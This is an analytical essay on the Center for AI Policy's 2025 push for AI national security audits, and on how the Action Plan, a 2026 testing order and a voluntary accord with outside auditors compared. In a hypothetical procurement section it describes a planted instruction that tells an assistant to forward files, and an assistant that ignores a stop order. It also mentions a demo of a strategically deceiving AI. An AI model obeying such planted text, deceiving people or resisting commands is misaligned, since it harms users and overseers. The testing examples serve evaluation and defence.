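The Romney bill, which CAIP had endorsed in December, answered several of these questions, so CAIP had at least one worked-out scheme it could cite. The comment also had limited room for detail, since it covered six proposals in 15 pages. Still, an official who liked the idea would have had to design most of it.

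The executive summary urged the administration to "introduce" the audits but did not call them "mandatory." That word appeared the next day in the headline of CAIP's press release, *CAIP Calls for Mandatory National Security Audits* (2025). The release also made a stronger prediction. The summary called it "likely" that AI would direct weapons and the grid, while Green-Lowe told the press that it "will soon" do so. CAIP may have softened the summary for officials who disliked mandates. Mandatory audits also faced a legal difficulty. If a regulator needed express authority from Congress, as CAIP believed, the White House probably could not have imposed them by itself.

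In *The Elite Eight*, CAIP claimed that industry and Congress supported the audits, but the quotations it gave show less support than that. Anthropic wanted the government to develop strong testing capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, wanted national security testing to continue. Google wanted officials to work with industry on standard protocols. In these quotations, none of the three asked for an outside audit that a company must pass before release. Of the sources CAIP cited, only the bipartisan bill came close to proposing one.

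### The other five proposals

CAIP's second proposal was to recognize frontier AI as essential infrastructure in order to gather data on cyberattacks. The government could not reliably tell how often intruders broke into AI companies, which mattered a great deal to CAIP's argument about theft. *The Elite Eight* repeated CAIP's January call for developers to report such breaches.

The third was faster research on explainability at the National Science Foundation (NSF). Engineers can't fully explain how a model reaches its answers, so they can't be sure what it will do next. CAIP thought some lines of research were promising but said academics lacked the computing power to pursue them. It proposed expanding the National AI Research Resource, a program that gives researchers access to computers and data.

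CAIP also wanted more field agents to enforce export controls on advanced chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces these controls, lacked staff and modern technology. CAIP's most precise request that month, made in *The Elite Eight*, was for an additional $75 million a year for staff and a one-time payment of $100 million for computer systems.

CAIP assumed that preventive measures would sometimes fail. In 2024, the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, had rehearsed the response to an AI security incident with companies. CAIP wanted the government to improve these exercises and "insist" that frontier developers take part in exercises that prepare for events such as autonomous cyberattacks and AI-assisted biological attacks.

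The last proposal, to protect American civilians against drone attacks, is only loosely related to the others. Drones may use AI, but auditing a frontier model would do little to stop a drone. The proposal did fit the security theme, and CAIP had also submitted a comment on drones to the Commerce Department. Two weeks later, drone attacks were only one of the scenarios for the emergency exercises.

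### The AI Action Plan of July 2025

The administration published its plan on 23 July 2025. The text, listed in AGORA's database of AI laws and policies as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), touches on every subject CAIP raised.

| CAIP's proposal | What the AI Action Plan contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party national security audits | Federal evaluation of frontier models "in partnership with" their developers; no outside auditor and no duty to take part | Partly adopted |
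| Cyber incident data, with frontier AI as essential infrastructure | A center for sharing information on AI security threats; no duty on AI companies to report breaches | Partly adopted |
| Explainability research at the NSF | A research program on interpretability, control and robustness, led by the Pentagon's research agency with the NSF's help | Adopted, under another agency |
| More agents to enforce export controls | More monitoring of exported chips, help from intelligence officials and possible location checks; no promise of more agents | Partly adopted |
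| Required participation in emergency planning | Response standards written with industry and revised federal playbooks; no duty on developers | Partly adopted |
| Protection of civilians from drones | Support for American drone manufacturing only | Absent |

CAIP and the administration agree most closely on explainability. The administration wrote that technologists "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output," and that this made advanced AI hard to use where lives are at stake. CAIP had made much the same point in March.

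On audits, CAIP and the administration agreed about the danger but wanted tests for different reasons. The administration accepted that the most powerful systems might soon help people carry out cyberattacks or make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It reasoned that risks in American models were "likely to be a preview" of what foreign adversaries would soon have. Tests of that kind gather intelligence, which doesn't require the power to stop a release, so they serve only the first of CAIP's two purposes.

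Wherever CAIP wanted to put a duty on AI developers, the plan relied on cooperation instead. But the administration did support compulsion in the plan's biosecurity section. It wanted to require every institution with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers, and to enforce this requirement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation." Conditions on federal money are easier to impose than rules for private companies, but the case against relying on voluntary promises would apply equally well to AI developers.

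Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI put the section on national security evaluations first in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (2025). He added that the plan's value would depend on how agencies carried it out.

### The testing order of June 2026

The administration went further after models became much better at hacking. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but restricted access to it. The company said the model could outperform all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Trump then planned to sign an order on testing but postponed the ceremony because he worried that the policy could weaken America's technological lead, according to Newsday (2026). He signed a version less than two weeks later, on 2 June. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days of access to new models before release. The final order asked for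 a month, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

Under the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), several agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models." Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, who get it early to protect critical infrastructure. Developers may also help officials choose those partners.

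Like CAIP's proposal, the order uses capability as the threshold and has models tested before release, but it differs in most other respects. Government agencies do the testing, and the tests cover only cyber capabilities. A separate set of voluntary agreements with the federal testing center covers chemical and biological risks. The order gives nobody the power to block a dangerous model, and Trump added a clause stating that it does not authorize "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement." In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation published a coalition letter asking the White House to release its framework for reviewing models, so that Congress could use it to write legislation.

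The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, published a proposal to add the outside assessor that the order lacks. The federation objected that the NSA both helps to set the standard and decides alone which models meet it, so nobody outside the government can catch a mistake. It wanted federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to test the models and report to the agencies, which would still make the final decision. These centers take no money from the developers they would assess. The federation estimated the cost at roughly $30–75 million in the first year and $20–50 million a year afterwards. Its proposal is close to a detailed version of what CAIP had sketched, although developers could still decline to take part.

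The administration's case against compulsory testing has changed little since February 2025. In the Action Plan, it argued that AI was "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage." In the 2026 order, Trump credited America's lead to the industry's talent and to the government's refusal to burden it with regulation. On this view, speed improves security because it puts the best defensive tools in American hands first, and a compulsory test that delayed a model by several months could do more harm than the risk it was meant to find. Voluntary cooperation also gives officials access to models without a court fight over their authority.

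The objection to mandatory testing has some merit. In March 2025, CAIP had no agreed set of tests to offer, and a badly designed requirement could have delayed harmless models while missing dangerous ones. But the administration did not measure the cost of mandatory testing or the benefit of avoiding it. The Federation of American Scientists also pointed out that developers may decide voluntary testing is not worth the trouble, which would leave the government unable to evaluate the models that worry it most.

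### The Accord and its auditors

Outside auditors became part of federal policy on 29 September 2026, when Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The companies' promises had no dates until a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. Michael Kratsios attended as director of OSTP, the office that had received CAIP's comment.

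Under the terms reported in the Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, each company is to set up its own safety team and engage an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, both of which are to monitor its models. By the same day, each company is to announce how it will introduce internal controls, which should monitor the models' alignment and ensure that they "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways." Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will also "aim" to have an independent committee of its board review compliance by then.

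The Accord's controls are closer to CAIP's proposal than the June order is in one respect. They deal with what a model might do by itself, which was the subject of CAIP's most serious warning, while the order is about what people might do with a capable model.

The largest difference is that the Accord is voluntary. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that a company faces no penalty for missing a date, and a developer that did not sign has made no commitments. The companies also hire their own auditors, who therefore depend on them for future work. CAIP wanted a model to pass before deployment, but the December commitments do not make release conditional on an auditor's approval, so a company could keep every dated promise and still release a model that its auditor thought unsafe. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors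 to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the commitments also set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

The task force also took up part of CAIP's second proposal. In October, it told AI companies to report incidents, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). The task force was mainly concerned with rogue behavior by AI systems, but CAIP had asked for reports of break-ins by outside hackers.

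### Why the matches do not show influence

CAIP was one of more than ten thousand commenters, and many of them wanted similar things, so any later policy that matched its comment was not necessarily a result of it. The Institute for Progress (2025), a think tank, asked for a "fast and effective" capacity to evaluate models for national security and for better enforcement of export controls. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025) concentrated on building trust in American AI and denying advantages to adversaries. Americans for Responsible Innovation argued for both American leadership and keeping powerful systems "under human control," so CAIP's framing was not unusual either.

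CAIP itself supplied some of the best evidence on this point in *The Elite Eight*, which was meant to show that its ideas had wide support. *The Elite Eight* quoted Google and business associations in favor of explainability research, and the US Chamber of Commerce on the resources needed for export enforcement. If the White House wanted to please someone by adopting these ideas, it could have had these more powerful organizations in mind rather than CAIP.

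Some overlap was also likely by chance. The government had suggested explainability, cybersecurity and export controls as topics before CAIP wrote its comment, and the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) counts 103 recommendations in the finished plan. An even simpler explanation for the 2026 measures is that they followed Anthropic's announcement of Mythos and a summer of incidents with OpenAI's agents.

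The comment may still have had some effect. Government Technology's *Govt., Industry Respond to Federal Info Request on AI Plan* mentioned CAIP's proposed audits in a round-up that also covered Anthropic and OpenAI. Commenters had to let the government reuse their text "without attribution," so officials could have borrowed from CAIP without crediting it. The best evidence of influence would be a proposal in the Action Plan that few other commenters had made. The most likely candidates are mandatory outside audits and protection from drones, and the plan contains neither.

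## Federal testing of AI and the end of CAIP's campaign

While CAIP waited for the AI Action Plan, it also tried to protect the government's existing AI testing. The AI Safety Institute still existed after Biden's order ended, but no statute established it, so a new Commerce Secretary could reshape it. Trump's nominee for the post, the financier Howard Lutnick, had taken no public position on AI.

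### Questions for the Commerce nominee

In a *Memo* (2025) of 28 January, the day before Lutnick's Senate hearing, CAIP listed five questions it hoped senators would ask him. The most important was whether he thought the institute, "or a reconstituted entity," was vital to American leadership in AI. The others were about America's role in setting global standards, protection for whistleblowers at AI companies, cybersecurity, and whether developers of the most powerful models should have to make minimum safety plans and share them with the government.

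The phrase "or a reconstituted entity" allowed Lutnick to keep the work but drop Biden's name for it. Robusto also expected a new name. He noted that the institute was popular with industry, since more than 45 organizations, including Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Palantir, had supported a law to make it permanent. CAIP wrongly claimed in its memo that the institute had "required" companies to report on how they trained their models. That duty came from Biden's order, and a different Commerce bureau had drafted the rule for it.

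In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Democratic Questions for the Record* (2025), the question closest to CAIP's came from Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat. She asked whether Lutnick would support NIST's continued work on AI standards and on tests of "reliability and safety." He replied that NIST should ensure American leadership on standards and promised to work with her and two Republican senators on legislation, but he did not mention testing.

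### Layoffs and demonstrations

On 19 February, the day after the Senate confirmed Lutnick, Axios reported that all of NIST's probationary employees expected to lose their jobs imminently, which would leave the institute "gutted." Probationary employees are recent hires, whom the government can dismiss more easily than other staff. Fortune (2025) reported that up to 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees were at risk.

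Green-Lowe responded the same day in *CAIP Responds to Reported Mass Layoffs at NIST's AI Safety Institute* (2025). He argued that cutting recent hires would do unusual damage at NIST because the government had only just begun serious work on AI safety, and most of its experts on catastrophic risks had therefore recently arrived from the private sector. Without them, the government would lose the "eyes and ears" it needed to spot nuclear and biological dangers. He called the savings "trivial" and the harm to national security "immense."

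Green-Lowe also appealed to Elon Musk, who was guiding DOGE, the government's cost-cutting effort. Musk had just bid $97 billion for OpenAI, saying he wanted to make it a "safety-focused force for good" again, and Green-Lowe asked him to keep NIST's AI experts for the same reason. He asked Lutnick to explain publicly how he would protect the experts' work.

The point about recent hires was good because it showed how a general staff cut could end AI testing without anyone deciding to end it. But Green-Lowe overstated the institute's role when he called it "the only office protecting us against catastrophe," because it could not compel a developer to submit a model or stop a release.

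The Hill reported the following week that some employees had received verbal notice, though the decision was apparently not yet final. The figure of 500 was an estimate for all of NIST, so it gives little indication of how many of the institute's testers left. The institute remained open, and a month later CAIP proposed giving it more work.

On 24 February, CAIP also brought teams from 14 universities to the Rayburn House Office Building to demonstrate AI risks to congressional staff. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, toured the exhibits for half an hour. According to *CAIP Showcases Advanced AI Risks to Congress in First-of-its-Kind Tech Exhibition* (2025), visitors tried tools that designed new viruses, faked people's voices and "misrepresented drone deployments." MIT AI Alignment showed an AI system that deceived strategically and automated phone attacks that could trick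 people on a large scale.

The Center for AI Policy later described the same event more dramatically, writing that visitors saw how AI can "seize control of armed drones," which is a much greater feat than misreporting where drones are. Such demonstrations can make an unfamiliar danger concrete for a busy staffer, but their builders choose the conditions.

### The letter on government purchasing

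OMB had until 24 March to revise Biden's two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI. CAIP sent its suggestions on 17 March and announced them the next day in *CAIP Letter to OMB Supports AI Testing in Government Procurement* (2025). CAIP asked OMB to keep and improve the requirement to test AI models before agencies buy them, and named five risks to test for.

Suppose the Department of Homeland Security wants an AI assistant that reads inspection reports from chemical plants, some of them classified, and drafts summaries and emails for its inspectors. Tests for the five risks might look like this:

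- Hallucinations, which CAIP defined as the frequency of erroneous outputs. Testers give the assistant 1,000 old reports that experts have already summarized. If 30 of its summaries contain errors, the department can expect about 600 faulty summaries a year from 20,000 reports.
- Control, or adherence to human commands. Testers tell the assistant to send no email without approval, then order it to stop halfway through a task. It fails if it sends the email or carries on.
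- Model security, or resilience against external attacks. Testers hide a sentence in one report that tells the assistant to forward its files to an outside address.
- Dangerous capabilities, or the capacity for destructive action. Chemists ask how to turn a plant's stock into a weapon and judge whether the answers would help an untrained person.
- Privacy, which CAIP defined as the protection of classified data. Testers plant invented secrets in the classified reports, log in as an employee without clearance, and try to extract them.

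The department could accept the 3% error rate if inspectors checked every summary. Those checks would not stop an assistant from leaking files, so the buyer most needs to know which kind of failure to expect, and a single overall score would hide that.

CAIP wanted the AI Safety Institute to coordinate this testing across the government. That would keep agencies from duplicating tests of the same model and give the institute a practical job that a cost-cutting administration might value.

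Purchasing rules had a better chance than most safety rules under a government that disliked regulation, because they bind the state only as a customer. A developer that refuses the tests loses a sale but can still release its model to everyone else without permission. The administration could also defend the tests as a way to avoid wasting public money. Trump had signed an order on trustworthy AI in government in December 2020, and the Consumer Federation of America's *Don't Use Untested and Opaque AI on Seniors, Vets and Consumers* (2025), a coalition letter, warned in January that dropping protections he had previously supported would be "a significant flip-flop."

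Purchasing rules don't apply to a developer that sells nothing to the government, and an agency may not test a model until months after the public has started using it. The rules also depend on the government's willingness to enforce them. Trump later ordered agencies to use only "neutral and objective" AI, but an article in Lawfare argued that the government was breaking this rule by using xAI's model Grok.

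### What OMB and the Commerce Department decided

OMB issued the new memoranda on 3 April, seventeen days after CAIP sent its letter, which probably left little time for the letter to change them. The White House said the memoranda would remove "unnecessary bureaucratic restrictions" while protecting privacy and civil rights.

M-25-21, which covers how agencies use AI, requires them to test "high-impact" systems before deployment, so CAIP got part of what it wanted. A system is high-impact if its output is the main basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as people's rights, their access to housing or credit, public safety, or critical infrastructure.

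In M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, OMB director Vought (2025) told agencies purchasing AI to seek tests "where practicable" in conditions close to those of real use. Agencies must also try to determine early whether a purchase is likely to involve high-impact uses. Contracts must permanently forbid vendors to train commercial models on an agency's non-public data without the agency's consent. The rules apply to contracts from solicitations issued at least 180 days after the memorandum.

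The main difference from CAIP's letter is that OMB starts from how an agency will use an AI system, while CAIP also wanted to know what the model could do if misused. If the assistant for chemical inspectors only edited their writing, the high-impact rules might not cover it, even if it could explain how to make nerve gas.

OMB also exempted national security systems and the intelligence agencies. A system built to hold classified information will usually count as a national security system, so Vought's memorandum would seldom apply to the data CAIP wanted to protect under "privacy." The memorandum's privacy rules cover personal information. Vought gave the task of sharing knowledge about AI purchases to the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, which was to publish guides and build an online library for agencies.

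The AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June. A NIST (2025) notice of 10 June described the change as a transformation "under the direction of President Trump." The Commerce Department told the center to work with companies through voluntary agreements, test for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and assess foreign models. This was the "reconstituted entity" that CAIP had asked about in January. CAISI kept the part of the institute's work that was easiest to justify as national security, but the dangers the department named did not include loss of human control.

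Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, wrote to Lutnick in August 2026 that CAISI still had no permanent leader. According to Khanna (2026), the administration had ousted the AI researcher Collin Burns four days after he took charge in April. That spring, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a stronger version of CAIP's purchasing idea. It urged the government to review the largest developers' models before release and to deny federal contracts to companies that failed the review, the Miami Herald reported. Such a review could influence what a company releases to the public if the company valued the contracts enough.

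### The Responsible AI Act

On 29 April 2025 CAIP published its preferred bill, the Responsible AI Act of 2025, which settled several questions that the March comment had left open. According to the Center for AI Policy (2025), the bill covered only the largest general-purpose systems and exempted any developer that spent less than $1 billion on training. Before deploying a covered system, a developer would need private, independent auditors to certify that its safeguards were adequate to prevent a catastrophe. A new federal office, the Frontier AI Administration, would review the audit and could demand more safeguards before issuing a permit.

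Green-Lowe explained the reasoning in *Please Donate to CAIP*, which he posted to an online forum in May. Some companies already hired outside evaluators, but often gave them only an early version of a model and too little time. He thought evaluators would have more bargaining power if the law required their work and a government office could block a release when an audit was inadequate.

Besides audits, the bill set security standards for the largest data centers and required them to verify their customers' identities. Wholesalers would have to report sales of 100 or more specialized AI chips in a quarter. People who together suffered at least $1 billion in damage from an AI disaster could sue. The government would also gain emergency powers to act against a system that was escaping human control.

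The $1 billion threshold exempted small companies, but money is an uncertain measure of danger. Even at $50,000 each, DeepSeek's reported 2,000 chips would have cost $100 million, so an American company that matched DeepSeek's efficiency could have built a very capable model without needing an audit.

CAIP used less national security language for the bill than it had in March. In the press release, Green-Lowe mentioned national security once, alongside public safety, and did not mention China. He spoke mostly of keeping AI under human control. CAIP's *Model Legislation* page was blunter, describing risks that could kill millions of people and calling the bill roughly the minimum needed for "a reasonable shot at survival."

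CAIP adapted to the new government mainly by changing the bill's design. Green-Lowe called the 2025 version "more Republican-friendly" than its predecessor because it relied more on private auditors and less on bureaucracy. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, had attacked the 2024 version in the libertarian magazine Reason because he considered its powers authoritarian. Green-Lowe replied in a letter to the editor that the critique was "deeply misleading," according to CAIP's summary of the letter.

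The revision only partly met such objections. *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), CAIP's summary of the earlier bill, lists permits, hardware monitoring, civil liability, a government office and emergency powers, all of which remained in 2025. Private auditors would do more of the work, but a developer would still need the government's permission to deploy, which is what matters to anyone who objects to licensing in principle. CAIP answered that voluntary promises fail because one reckless company is enough to cause a disaster.

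### The closure and Green-Lowe's later views

CAIP had little time to promote the bill. Green-Lowe wrote in the May post that the group had about $150,000 in cash and spent $133,000 a month, mostly on its ten-person team, so it could operate only until the end of May. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported that CAIP had shut down for lack of funding. The newsletter came out the week of the AI+ Expo in Washington, which ran from 2 to 4 June according to NewsUSA's *AI Expo 2025 Showcases Emerging Technology* (2025). CAIP therefore closed around the start of June, about seven weeks before the administration published the AI Action Plan.

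The immediate cause of CAIP's closure was that donors who had given readily in 2024 stopped giving. Some told Green-Lowe that politics no longer seemed an effective way to make AI safer, and others preferred different projects or had heard doubts about CAIP. In *The Center for AI Policy Has Shut Down* (2025), Tristan Williams, who had worked on CAIP's policy team, put more of the blame on the group itself. He wrote that it had hired too quickly, lacked some technical expertise and disagreed internally about its direction. He also thought donors set too high a bar for political advocacy. Neither man named the change of administration as a direct cause.

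Green-Lowe did not rule out persuading Republicans. In the comments on his *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* (2025), he attributed their opposition to a general dislike of regulation and a wish to reject everything Biden had done. He wrote that the Republican staffers he met in 2025 "weren't hostile" to reducing catastrophic risks and were waiting for the administration's official position in the Action Plan. Staffers have reason to be polite to visitors, so this is modest evidence of how they would have advised their bosses to vote.

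Green-Lowe was more critical of the advocates who had worked with Biden. He thought they had gone around Congress to get an order that only one party supported, which made later legislation more difficult. He also thought a duty to report would have reduced the danger only slightly. Another participant replied that having to report bad results gives a company a strong reason to improve them. That is plausible, but the benefit lasted only as long as the order did. Green-Lowe preferred legislation because Congress rarely repeals its own laws. By the same reasoning, anything CAIP won from OMB or the White House that spring would have been just as easy for the next president to cancel.

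He said CAIP's strategy was mainly to have a bill ready for when a crisis made Congress want one. He had not been especially optimistic that it would pass before then.

Green-Lowe was also franker on the forum about competition with China. He argued that the bill's security rules would widen America's lead by more than its audits would narrow it. He also supported binding international agreements, which he had left out of the Stargate essay. When a commenter worried that regulation would weaken American companies, he answered that the country should be willing to give up "a little bit of American influence" to avoid a large risk of civilizational collapse. In January he had told the new administration that CAIP shared its goal of dominance, but he evidently shared it only as long as dominance and safety required the same policies.
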